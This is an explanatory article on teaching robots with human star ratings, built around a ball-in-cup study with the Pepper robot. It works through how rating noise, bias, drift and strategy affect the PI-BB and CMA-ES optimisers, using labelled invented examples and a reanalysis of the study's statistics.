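# Whether untrained users rate robots consistently, and how rating noise affects learning from human feedback

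## Teaching a robot by rating it, and what a consistent rating strategy means

In learning from human ratings, a person watches a robot attempt a task and scores each attempt, and an algorithm uses the scores to change later attempts. The person does not program or demonstrate the movement. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. That signal usually comes from a formula applied to sensor data, but here it comes from a person. The method is attractive because people without technical training might use it to teach robots new skills at home. Whether they can depends on how they score attempts without instructions and how much their errors impair the robot's learning.

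In one such session, a person sits facing Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which holds a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string. Pepper swings its arm, and the ball flies up and comes down somewhere near the cup. The person then rates the swing on a tablet on the robot, from one star ("not good at all") to five ("very good"). The person chooses two stars, and Pepper swings again, a little differently. Vollmer and Hemion (2018) built this setup for a laboratory test, reported in *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function*. They told participants the aim of the game and the meaning of the stars, but nothing about the algorithm or how to distribute the stars over good and bad swings. A person in that position is called an untrained user or, in much of the literature, a naive user.

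Each complete swing is called a roll-out. The policy determines the swing, and here it consists of 150 numbers that shape the paths of five joints in the robot's arm. The optimiser is the algorithm that changes those numbers in response to the scores, either to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost. Vollmer and Hemion's optimiser minimises a cost, so their program subtracts the number of stars from six, which turns five stars into a cost of 1 and one star into a cost of 5. The optimiser also adds variation to the swings, because a robot that repeated one swing exactly would never find a better one. This variation is called exploration, and it is why the person sees a series of slightly different attempts.

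A rating is a score for a single roll-out on a fixed scale. In a comparison, the person instead watches two swings and picks the better one. In the Pepper session, the stars go straight to the optimiser. Many other systems put a reward model in between, which is a function fitted to people's scores that predicts the score of a swing nobody has rated. Researchers are still developing such methods for ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for instance, describes one that learns a reward function from robot behaviour that people have sorted into rating classes.

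The usual alternative to asking a person for ratings is a hand-written cost function, which is laborious to set up. In the ball-in-cup game, for example, the natural cost is the distance between ball and cup when the falling ball passes the height of the cup. To measure it, Vollmer and Hemion needed a side camera to find the exact frame in which this happened and an overhead camera to measure the distance in that frame. They had to choose cameras fast enough for the ball, control the lighting, and add rules for when the cup or the robot's arm hid the ball. A ball that hit the rim and bounced away still got the same cost as a wide miss. Swings too weak to lift the ball to the cup would have required more rules.

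For other tasks, it is hard to decide what to measure. Daniel, Viering and colleagues say in *Active Reward Learning* (2014) that no reliable measure of success exists for grasping, and they warn that hand-written rewards often produce behaviour the designer did not want. Demonstration doesn't always solve the problem, because a person must be able to throw a basketball to show a robot how. Judging a throw is easier. In *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* (2013), Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier assume that ordered categories can be easier to work with than numerical rewards, which they consider reasonable for some applications but not in general. Their example is a doctor who might say that a patient is doing well but would be reluctant to put a precise number on it. A five-star scale also consists of ordered categories, though most algorithms do arithmetic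 with the ratings.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

A rating strategy is the rule, stated or implicit, that a person uses to turn what they see into a score. Such a strategy can be consistent in at least four senses, and it may be consistent in one sense but very inconsistent in another.

The first three meanings correspond to a division that *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes from Klaus Krippendorff's work on the reliability of data. Stability is agreement with oneself, as when a person gives the same swing the same number of stars on a later occasion. Reproducibility is agreement with other people. Accuracy is agreement with a given standard, or ground truth, such as the measured distance of the ball from the cup. The fourth meaning is that the ratings fit the assumptions of the algorithm that uses them.

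The invented ratings below show how these differ. Six people watch four swings, A to D, and then the same four in reverse order. Each cell gives the stars from the first and the second viewing. Lena gives the opening swing three stars, then gives each later swing four if it is better than the one before it and two if it is worse.

| Rater and strategy | A (40 cm off) | B (20 cm) | C (30 cm) | D (10 cm) | Same stars twice | Average stars follow distance |
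|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: distance from the cup | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| Omar: distance, one star more generous | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| Paul: distance, with wandering attention | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 1 of 4 | yes |
| Lena: better or worse than the last swing | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 2 of 4 | no |
| Fay: liveliness of the swing | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | reversed |
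| Ida: always one star | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | no order at all |

Ida agrees with herself perfectly and tells the optimiser nothing. For this reason statisticians distrust a plain percentage of matches and correct it for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the best known correction, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matches, and P_e is the share expected by chance given how often each score occurs. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Ida both shares are 1, so κ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. For Paul both are 0.25, so his κ is 0. Lena's is about 0.27. Four swings are far too few for a serious estimate, but in this example Lena is more consistent than Paul by this measure, even though his averages put the swings in the right order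 and hers do not.

Agreement between people also depends on how it is measured. Ruth and Omar never give the same swing the same number of stars, and neither do Ruth and Fay. But Ruth's and Omar's scores rise and fall together exactly, while Ruth's and Fay's move in opposite directions. James notes more generally that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly and still be offset from one another, so a correlation and a count of exact matches measure different things.

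Raters can agree with one another and still judge the wrong thing. Ten people with Fay's taste for a lively swing would agree completely, and an optimiser that followed their ratings would move the ball away from the cup. Psychologists distinguish reliability, which means measuring consistently, from validity, which means measuring the intended quantity. James stresses that agreement between raters establishes only reliability. A ground truth helps to settle whether the ratings are valid, if it is sound. When a ball hits the rim and bounces off, a person in the room may well judge the swing better than the cameras do.

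Fit to the algorithm is the least familiar of the four meanings, because it depends on both the person and the software. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, point out that established methods use the same feedback differently. TAMER uses it as the reward itself, policy shaping as a judgment of whether an action was correct, and COACH as a measure of how much better the action was than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation. Lena's scores might suit an algorithm designed for ratings that compare each swing with the one before, but they suit rather poorly an algorithm that places all swings on one scale. Yu and colleagues also note that the steps of a scale need not be equal in a person's mind. The move from 5 to 7 may seem larger or smaller than the move from 3 to 5, and any algorithm that averages stars ignores this difference.

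Many algorithms carry an explicit model of the person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a common choice is the Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics. Weng and colleagues use the form that applies to comparisons. If two behaviours have true values u and v, the probability that the person prefers the one worth u is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(u − v)))

The constant c is the person's precision. At c = 0 the person chooses at random, and as c grows their choices approach perfect accuracy. With c = 1 and a difference in value of 2, the person picks the better behaviour about 88 per cent of the time. A person who fits this model makes mistakes most often when two behaviours are nearly equal in value, and never systematically prefers the worse one.

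Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object to that picture in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. They argue that human feedback is personal, depends on context, and is liable to change during the interaction, whereas most models describe one static, unbiased human. If they are right, a sensible person can still be inconsistent in this fourth sense just by differing from the person the designer had in mind.

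### Noise, bias, drift and strategy

"Noisy" is the usual word for what is wrong with human ratings, and it covers at least four different things. A rough formula separates them. Suppose person i rates roll-out x at time t:

stars = s_i(x) + b_i + d_i(t) + ε

Here, s_i(x) is the score that the person's strategy assigns to the roll-out, b_i is a constant tendency to rate high or low, d_i(t) is the change in the person's standard over time, and ε is an error that averages to zero over many ratings.

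The term ε is random noise, such as when Paul looks away for a moment and gives a swing two stars that he would otherwise have given three. More data reduces this error. If a single rating typically misses by one star, the average of n independent ratings misses by about 1/√n, so sixteen ratings of the same swing reduce the error to a quarter of a star. A robot in training rarely gets sixteen ratings of one swing. It usually gets one, so the averaging has to happen across similar swings, which is one purpose of a reward model.

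In its simplest form, bias is b_i, such as Omar's extra star. A thousand more ratings from Omar would give a very precise estimate that is still one star too high. Ratings from other people help only if some of them err in the other direction. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that such error is hard to detect when human feedback is the only source of reward. They suggest measuring a person's bias against a reference set of behaviours whose value the experimenter already knows from another source, then correcting for it. So extra data can correct bias, but it has to be a different kind of data. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* makes the same distinction in the theory of reinforcement learning: most methods allow for random noise in the reward, but the problem is harder when the observed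 reward may be a biased estimate of the true one.

Drift, d_i(t), is the change in a person's rating standard over time. Early in a session, a swing that misses by 20 centimetres may be the best so far and earn four stars. Twenty minutes later, after several hits, the same miss earns two. Collecting more ratings does not by itself remove drift, because the person is using a different standard by then. An experimenter who shows some old swings again at intervals can estimate the change and allow for it. However, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* mentions that repeating items can lead to tiredness and carelessness, both of which grow with the length of the task. Drift can also reflect improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people who label persuasion techniques in texts, compares each person's labels from before the main work with their labels for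 the same texts afterwards. In a design like that, someone who has learned to do the job better will disagree with their earlier labels.

Raters with different strategies differ in s_i itself. Ruth scores distance and Fay scores liveliness, and neither is making a mistake by her own standard. Pooling their stars would train the robot towards a compromise that neither wants. (In the table, their scores add up to five for every swing, so the pooled signal is the same for every swing.) More ratings from each person can reveal which strategy that person follows, and James describes models that learn a separate representation of each rater for this purpose. But no number of ratings can settle which strategy should guide the robot's training.

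Lena's case is harder to classify because her rule never changes, but her stars depend on the order of the swings, which looks like noise in a table of repeated ratings. If she saw the four swings many times in shuffled order, her average ratings would eventually rank them correctly, since a good swing beats the one before it more often than a poor swing does. But a learning robot's attempts come in the order its learning produces them, and once they are all good, Lena will still give about half of them two stars.

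### Two starting assumptions

Vollmer and Hemion report that researchers commonly assume human feedback is "a noisy and unreliable reward signal", which a designer must treat before an algorithm can use it. Daniel and colleagues assume noise even in ratings from experts. They write the rating of an outcome o as f(o) + η, where η is random error with a mean of zero, and fit a probabilistic reward model that estimates both f and the size of the error. The robot asks for a new rating only when the model's prediction is uncertain enough to justify the effort. Weng and colleagues likewise assume that a tutor answers correctly only with a certain probability.

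Vollmer and Hemion also cite Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) for the same assumption, but the problem described in that paper is trainers' consistent tendency to favour praise. This is a bias in the sense above, so filtering out random noise would not remove it. Knox and Stone recommend choosing an algorithm that suits the way people give reward, because they doubt that trainers can always adapt to the algorithm, even with instruction and practice.

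Vollmer and Hemion themselves took a standard optimiser, changed nothing to accommodate human error, and replaced the camera measurements with the stars on the tablet. They wanted to find out whether it could work with the scores of untrained users, "noisy or not". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since one is about ratings and the other is about what an optimiser can tolerate. Omar's extra star makes no difference to an optimiser that uses only the order of the swings, but it may greatly affect one that adds up rewards over time.

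## How an optimiser turns ratings into changes of movement, and what rating errors do to it

How an extra star changes the robot's movement depends on the optimiser. Vollmer and Hemion use an evolution strategy, one of a family of algorithms that vary a solution at random and move towards the variants that score best. These algorithms treat the movement as a black box. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial on the best-known member of the family, defines a black-box problem as one in which the scores of the solutions already tried are the only accessible information. Each of Pepper's swings gives the optimiser 150 numbers and one score, with nothing to indicate which part of the swing went wrong.

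Hansen's algorithm is called CMA-ES, where CMA stands for covariance matrix adaptation. *Policy Improvement Methods* (Stulp and Sigaud, 2012) introduces a simpler relative, PI-BB ("policy improvement with black-box optimisation"), and shows that it is a special case of CMA-ES. PI-BB learned faster and reached lower final costs on five simple tasks than the more elaborate algorithm it was derived from, though Stulp and Sigaud note that those tasks were particularly well suited to black-box methods. PI-BB is easier to follow by hand than CMA-ES.

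### One batch, step by step

The starting point is a demonstration. For *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function*, Vollmer and Hemion recorded a swing by guiding Pepper's arm by hand. They chose one with too much momentum, so that the ball flew over the cup. The numbers fitted to that recording were the first mean, the centre around which the optimiser searches. Each cycle of PI-BB then has five steps:

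1. The optimiser draws K new sets of numbers around the current mean θ. Each is θ_k = θ + ε_k, where ε_k is random and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix, Σ, sets how widely the draws scatter and in which directions. Pepper's batches had K = 10.
2. The robot performs each swing and the person rates it, which gives a cost J_k.
3. The optimiser turns the costs into weights P_k, with large weights for low costs.
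4. The new mean is the weighted average of the batch, θ_new = Σ_k P_k θ_k.
5. The optimiser adjusts the amount of exploration and returns to the first step.

The third step is where rating errors enter. The weight of swing k is

P_k = exp(−h (J_k − J_min) / (J_max − J_min)) / S

J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest costs in the batch, and dividing by S, the sum of the exponentials, makes the weights add up to 1. The fraction inside the exponential is the normalised cost, which runs from 0 for the best swing to 1 for the worst. The constant h, the eliteness factor, sets how strongly the best swings dominate. *Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation* (Stulp and Sigaud, 2012) uses the usual value, h = 10, which gives the best swing about 22,000 times the weight of the worst.

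CMA-ES uses only the order of the costs, not their size. It sorts the batch by cost, discards the worse half, and gives the rest fixed weights by rank. With Hansen's default formula and a batch of ten, the best five get about 46, 27, 16, 8.5 and 2.5 per cent of the weight.

The fifth step also varies. In *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization*, Stulp and Oudeyer (2017) describe a PI-BB that re-estimates Σ from the same weighted swings, so that exploration grows in directions that have worked well. The versions used with people are often simpler. Vollmer and Hemion call their optimiser CMA-ES, but they list a fixed decay that multiplied the covariance by 0.8 after every batch, regardless of the ratings. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues taught Pepper the same game with star ratings and PI-BB, using a factor of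 0.77378.

### Five swings and several raters

This example uses invented numbers and does not reconstruct any study. Suppose the quality of a swing depends on a single number. The current mean is 0, the five swings in the batch lie at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and the target is somewhere beyond +2. Ruth, who rates by distance, gives them one, two, three, four and five stars, in that order.

| Swing | Stars | Cost | Normalised cost | Exponential | Weight |
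|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.0067 | 0.0062 |
| +1 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0821 | 0.0753 |
| +2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9179 |

The weighted average is 0.9179 × 2 + 0.0753 × 1, minus a small amount for the two swings on the wrong side, or about 1.91, so the mean moves almost all the way to the best swing. With h = 5, it would move about 1.61.

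Different rating habits produce different moves. In the last column of the next table, CMA-ES breaks ties at random, so some entries are averages over the possible tie-breaks.

| Rating habit | Stars for −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | Move with PI-BB | Move with CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: distance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Omar: one star more, but at most five | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1.47 | 1.50 on average |
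| Lena: better or worse than the last swing | 1, 1, 5, 3, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 on average |
| Ida: always one star | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Three stars for all, with one slip of the finger | 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 | −1.00 | −0.66 on average |

Adding a constant to every rating shifts J_k, J_min and J_max by the same amount, so the differences in the formula don't change. Stretching all the ratings by a common factor also cancels out. According to Hansen, CMA-ES behaves the same under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order. Algorithms that add up rewards step by step are not protected against a constant offset, which can trap them in loops. Omar's generosity would therefore have no effect here if the scale had a sixth star. Because it stops at five, his two best swings get the same rating, and the optimiser loses part of the step by treating them as equally good.

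Ida's identical ratings are the extreme case of the same problem. They make the PI-BB formula divide zero by zero, so a programmer has to decide which weights to use instead. Equal weights are the natural choice, and here they leave the mean at 0 because the five swings lie symmetrically around it. A real batch of ten random draws is never exactly symmetrical, so equal weights shift the mean at random by about 0.32 of the exploration's standard deviation in each of the 150 directions. CMA-ES with random tie-breaking shifts it by about 0.56.

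Lena saw the swings in the order +1, +2, −1, 0, −2. She gave the first swing three stars, then five to any swing better than the one before it and one to any that was worse. The fours and twos she used in the earlier table would have had exactly the same effect, because the formula stretches every batch to the full range. The middling swing at 0 got five stars because it followed a bad one. That puts it level with the best swing of the batch, so the mean moves only half as far as it could. Her result depends heavily on the order. Over all 120 possible orders, the average move is about 1.1. In two of them the mean moves away from the target. One of these is +2, +1, 0, −2, −1, which moves it 0.98 in the wrong direction. Her ratings contain information about which way to move, but this optimiser fails to use nearly half of it.

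In the last row of the table, someone who finds all the swings equally mediocre gives each three stars, but accidentally gives one a fourth. Since PI-BB divides by the range of the batch, that single star becomes the largest difference possible, and the mean jumps to the wrong swing. In a batch of ten, PI-BB would give that swing 99.96 per cent of the weight, while CMA-ES would give it 46 per cent. Normalisation keeps a person's generosity with stars from affecting the optimiser, but it also amplifies small errors when the person sees no differences.

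Stulp and Sigaud compared several weighting rules on a simulated arm with ten joints and found very similar learning curves for nearly all of them. But a formula computed the scores, without the errors a human rater makes, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would compare on human ratings.

Both algorithms compare each swing only with the others in its batch. Ruth can therefore become stricter between batches without affecting the optimiser, but the same change halfway through a batch distorts the weights. Hindemith and colleagues name three drawbacks of absolute ratings: scales differ between users, early experience anchors the scale, and standards drift. Much of this is harmless for such an optimiser with a single teacher, but it becomes more serious when old scores stay in the calculation. In *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning*, Beierling and Vollmer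 (2024) updated a minigolf-playing arm after every judgement and kept earlier rewards, with a decay factor of 0.9. Their participants gave preferences between two movements. If they had given star ratings instead, a change of standard would have made old and new swings incomparable.

### Small steps and a fixed schedule

With a fixed exploration schedule, a step of 1.00 instead of 1.91 can prevent learning from ever succeeding, rather than just making it take about twice as long.

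Multiplying the covariance by 0.8 multiplies the standard deviation of the exploration by √0.8, or about 0.894. As long as the target is far off, each batch looks like the one before on a smaller scale, and if the person keeps rating in the same way, the mean moves by the same fraction of a shrinking spread. The total distance after eight batches is therefore

1 + 0.894 + 0.894² + … + 0.894⁷ = (1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − √0.8) ≈ 5.6

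times the first step. With Hindemith and colleagues' factor it is about 5.3 times. Even an endless session under the 0.8 schedule could cover only about 9.5 times the first step.

If the target is at 8, Ruth's first step of 1.91 is large enough for the mean to reach it in the sixth batch, and the mean could move as far as 10.7 by the end of the session. If Lena's later steps are as large relative to the exploration width as her first, her mean is at 5.6 when the session ends. She would need seventeen batches of ten ratings, 170 in all, to reach 8, and she could never reach a target at 10. By the eighth batch, the exploration has shrunk to 46 per cent of its original width, and the robot repeats much the same unsuccessful swing with small variations. This is called premature convergence, and it can happen without any gross error in the ratings. Vollmer and Hemion report it for the participants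 who said they had rated each swing against the one before.

According to Hansen, an optimiser should have no built-in tendency to widen or narrow its search when the scores carry no information, because a tendency to narrow can make it converge prematurely when selection is weak or improvements fail to appear. A fixed decay builds in a tendency to narrow. Hansen's sample program instead widens the search by at least 22 per cent when the best score in a batch equals the one about 70 per cent of the way down the ranking, and prints a warning that the scoring needs rethinking. After the same batch, the fixed schedule narrows the search by about 11 per cent.

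Full CMA-ES sets the width of its search using the evolution path, a running sum of recent steps. If successive steps point in the same direction, the path grows longer than random steps would make it, and the search widens. If the steps cancel out, the search narrows. The PI-BB that Stulp and Oudeyer describe has no such path but reaches a similar result by re-estimating Σ. Stulp and Sigaud tested this kind of re-estimation in a related algorithm on their simulated arm, starting from exploration levels of 10², 10⁴ and 10⁶. In all three cases the level adjusted itself to about 10^2.8, after first rising where it had started too low. Across the three starting levels, the final cost was 8 ± 7 with adaptation and 35 ± 43 without, in the same units. They also added a little constant exploration after every update to guard against premature convergence.

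Vollmer and Hemion recommend adaptive exploration for this reason, but it probably would not be enough by itself in a session of 80 ratings. Stulp and Sigaud used 200 updates of twenty trials each, or 4,000 trials, for one learning session. A covariance matrix for 150 numbers has 11,325 separate entries, far more than 80 ratings can determine. The width of the search is a single number and easier to learn. But with Hansen's default settings for 150 numbers and batches of ten, the evolution path used to adjust it averages over roughly thirty batches, and Pepper's session had only eight. A designer could choose faster settings, at the risk of reacting to noise. Slower decay or a wider start would also let the search reach further, but both would leave the robot's movements varying more towards the end, when the person would like to see it succeed.

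### How much a given correlation is worth

The five-swing example had one rater who judged distance perfectly and others with peculiar habits. Most real raters fall somewhere in between, and a short derivation shows how much their accuracy helps the optimiser.

Let q_k be the true quality of swing k and z_k the person's score for it, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that scores and qualities are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that their relationship is a straight line with scatter around it. Let r be their correlation and σ_q the standard deviation of quality within the batch. Given the score, the expected quality is then

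E[q_k | z_k] = q̄ + r σ_q z_k

where q̄ is the average quality. The optimiser computes its weights from the scores alone. The expected quality of the weighted average is therefore

q̄ + r σ_q E[Σ_k P_k z_k]

The last expectation, written i, depends only on the weighting rule and the batch size, because the rescaled scores of good and bad raters have the same bell-shaped distribution. The expected gain in quality per batch is i × r × σ_q. For CMA-ES with ten swings, i is about 1.11, so the expected gain is about 1.11 standard deviations of quality with a perfect rater and about 0.56 with a rater whose r is 0.5. A rater like Fay, whose taste favours worse swings, has a negative r and makes the robot worse.

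The result assumes that quality changes roughly in a straight line across the batch, so that the averaged swing is about as good as the swings are on average. Where quality curves, the random sideways shifts described for Ida also do damage. These shifts are as large for a good rater as for a bad one, so a low r reduces progress without reducing them.

The formula also quantifies the loss from a coarse rating scale. If a person perceives quality perfectly and spreads the ratings evenly over five stars, the correlation r between stars and quality is still about 0.94. If the same person uses only two of the five levels, each for half the swings, r falls to about 0.80. A person can therefore teach well without making fine distinctions, as long as their ratings vary within every batch.

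That last condition is harder to meet than the correlation for a whole session suggests. In Vollmer and Hemion's study, the correlation between participants' star ratings and the distances measured by the cameras averaged 0.72. A session contains early swings that miss widely and, if learning works, late swings that hit, which are easy to tell apart. Within a batch the swings are similar, and several participants complained that they all looked the same. If rating errors stay the same size while the differences in quality shrink, the correlation must fall.

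A calculation gives an idea of how far. Suppose that r is 0.72 over the session and that all the rest is random error. The variance of the error is then about 0.93 times the variance of quality. If the spread of quality within a batch is half the spread over the session, the correlation within the batch is

r = √(0.25 / (0.25 + 0.93)) ≈ 0.46

and with a third of the spread it is about 0.33. The schedule makes this worse. As exploration shrinks, the swings in a batch become more alike, and a person who starts at 0.46 is down to about 0.23 in the eighth batch. The total progress over eight batches is then only 4.3 times the first step, instead of 5.6.

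The correlation over a whole session can also understate how useful a person's ratings are. Someone whose standards rise as the robot improves, and who uses the full range of stars in every batch, will have only a modest correlation over the session. Their ratings would still be excellent for the optimiser, which only compares swings within a batch. A correlation computed batch by batch would be a better measure of what the optimiser can use than one computed over all eighty swings.

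### What helps against noise, and what it costs

Researchers on evolution strategies have studied noisy scores for decades, mostly scores from measuring instruments and simulations. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes the damage as misranking, in which noise disturbs the sorting of the batch and worse candidates take the places of better ones. The usual remedies are to score each candidate several times, enlarge the batch, or take smaller steps. They work, but each requires more ratings, and a person watching a robot has limited time and patience to give them.

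The most common way to reduce random rating error is to score each candidate several times and average the scores. Averaging M scores divides the random error by √M, and Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, recommend making M large enough that the remaining error is well below the difference between the candidates. If two swings differ in merit by half a star and a person's random error has a standard deviation of one star, one rating of each swing will put them in the right order 64 per cent of the time. Averaging four ratings of each raises this to 76 per cent, and averaging sixteen raises it to 92 per cent. Rating eighty swings sixteen times each would take 1,280 ratings.

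Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the same person also likes lively movement, which adds three quarters of a star to their rating of the worse swing. A single pair of ratings now gives the right order 43 per cent of the time, and averaging sixteen pairs gives it only 24 per cent of the time. Averaging leaves less random error to hide the bias, so the optimiser follows the person's taste more closely. Bias does this harm only when it varies from swing to swing.

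A larger batch averages rating errors over different swings instead of over repeated ratings of the same swing. Hansen advises increasing the batch size for robustness and warns strongly against going below the default, which is nineteen for 150 numbers. Vollmer and Hemion used batches of ten. They had only eighty swings in total, because sessions had to be kept to a reasonable length, so larger batches would have meant fewer updates. By the selection formula, eight batches of ten under the 0.8 schedule can improve quality by about 6.2 times its initial standard deviation if the rater is perfect. Four batches of twenty can improve it by about 4.1 times, with less random sideways movement. Which is better depends on how far off the first demonstration was, which nobody knows in advance.

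Hansen also notes that on noisy problems it can help to move the mean only part of the way towards the weighted average while exploring more widely, so that the swings in a batch differ more and are easier to rank. This would suit human raters, but under a fixed schedule, halving each step halves the distance the robot can ever cover, unless the initial exploration is widened to match. Hansen's rule for the width of the search also fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the scores are very noisy.

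Studies in this literature use far more evaluations than a person could provide. Dinu and colleagues tested a version of CMA-ES that recalculates the best number of repeats as it runs. On artificial test functions with twenty variables and ten million scores per run, it reached an error of at most 0.00004 in about 27 per cent of runs, against 14 per cent for the best of four established methods and none for the worst. One of those four, a fixed plan in three stages, starts with a hundred evaluations per candidate and ends with ten thousand. These methods suit a computer that can evaluate a candidate in microseconds. They also assume that errors are independent and bell-shaped, which is doubtful for a person, who remembers giving a swing three stars a minute ago and is likely to give it three again.

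More repeats do not guarantee success, even in theory. According to *Noisy Optimization* (2014), a fixed number of repeats per candidate is enough for fast convergence if the noise shrinks at least slightly faster than the remaining error as the search nears the optimum. Human ratings may meet this condition at the very end of learning, because a ball in the cup is hard to misjudge. They are less likely to meet it just before then, when all the swings are near misses and the person is as uncertain as ever.

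One idea from this work is easier to apply to people. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) explains that a variant called uncertainty-handling CMA-ES picks a few candidates from each batch at random and scores them twice. According to Dinu and colleagues, the algorithm then compares the rankings before and after rescoring, and increases the number of repeats only if the order has changed substantially. With a human teacher, this check would take two or three extra ratings per batch. An unstable order would be a reason to stop shrinking the exploration, since the swings have already become too similar for this person to tell apart. Otherwise, the optimiser could carry on as before.

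## A laboratory test in which novices taught a robot ball-in-cup with five stars

*A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function* had none of these safeguards, because Vollmer and Hemion intended the system as a baseline for more advanced methods.

Twenty-six people took part, recruited through flyers and advertisements around the campus of Bielefeld University, at children's daycare centres and in gyms. The 14 women and 12 men were between 19 and 70 years old, with an average age of 39, and had little or no experience with robots. An experimenter explained in German that Pepper had to get the ball into the cup by moving, showed each participant how to enter a rating or replay a swing, and said that the number of ratings was fixed. The experimenter did not demonstrate a good swing, because that could have given participants ideas about what to reward. Participants knew that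 two cameras were filming, but not that a program would later compute distances from the film.

Participants heard nothing about how to distribute the stars, but in its programmed introduction, Pepper asked them to help by telling it how good each try was. This request to judge each swing by itself may have discouraged some people from comparing one swing with another.

The experimenter then blindfolded Pepper, and the participant rated 82 movements: the recorded demonstration, eight batches of ten exploratory swings, and a final swing that used the last mean with no added variation. A successful session could take as little as 20 minutes. Afterwards each participant filled in a questionnaire and gave a short interview about their strategy. For comparison, Vollmer and Hemion ran 15 sessions with an empty chair, using the same starting swing and settings. In these sessions, the optimiser received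 the distance measured by the cameras.

### Users against cameras

Training with cameras gave slightly better results than training by users on all five measures of success, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods worked equally well. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Standard deviations are in brackets.

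| Measure | Camera sessions | User sessions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final swing was a hit | 80% | 61.5% | 0.221 |
| Distance of the final swing, in pixels | 14.4 (11.2) | 21.9 (20.2) | 0.136 |
| Average distance in the last batch, in pixels | 25.9 (16.0) | 27.8 (21.7) | 0.556 |
| Number of hits | 20.3 (11.8) | 18.0 (15.0) | 0.513 |
| Number of swings until the first hit | 27.2 (17.0) | 28.6 (19.4) | 0.834 |

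In the overhead image, a ball in the cup lies within about 15 pixels of the centre, and a ball that passes just beside the cup is more than 20 pixels away. The average final distance of 21.9 pixels in the user sessions therefore reflects many hits and some wide misses.

Two of the p-values do not match the published averages and standard deviations. A recalculation gives about 0.76 for the distance in the last batch and 0.61 for the number of hits, so both differences remain statistically insignificant.

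The last row of the table leaves out sessions without a hit, which makes the users look better than they were. The published test has 31 degrees of freedom, so it compared 33 sessions, and the averages fit only if 13 of these were camera sessions and 20 were user sessions. Pepper therefore apparently never got the ball into the cup in two of the 15 camera sessions and six of the 26 user sessions. In sessions with a hit, the two groups were about equally fast. A larger share of user sessions had no hit (23 per cent against 13 per cent), but this difference could easily be chance in groups this small.

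Vollmer and Hemion also sorted the user sessions by how the learning went, but they stated no numerical rule for this. They counted 17 sessions as successful, of which twelve converged early and five converged late. In six others the exploration converged prematurely, and the remaining three were unsuccessful. Since only 16 of the 26 final swings were hits, at least one successful session ended with a miss. Two of the camera sessions were also unsuccessful, so even an accurate and perfectly steady measure of distance did not guarantee that this optimiser would learn the game.

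### Strategies and outcomes

The outcome of a session went closely with what the person reported rating.

| What the person reported rating | People | Successful | Premature | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between ball and cup | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Each swing against the previous one | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Momentum of the swing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular (spontaneous ratings) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
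| Individual strategies | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All fifteen people who rated distance taught Pepper successfully, compared with two of the other eleven. If strategy didn't affect the outcome, a split this uneven would occur about once in 57,000 samples. The success rates for individual strategies are much less certain. Fifteen successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, and no successes out of four are compatible with a true rate as high as 60 per cent.

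The four people who compared each swing with the previous one rated as Lena does in the earlier examples, and the small steps and shrinking exploration described there would explain why their robots got stuck. The failure therefore came from combining this way of rating with this optimiser, and an algorithm designed for comparisons might have learned well from the same people.

Rating swings by their momentum works at first, because the robot's first swing was too strong and a gentler one brought the ball closer to the cup. Past a certain point, a gentler swing makes the ball fall short, and anyone who still rates gentler swings higher is teaching the robot the wrong movement. One of the two people who reported using this strategy succeeded.

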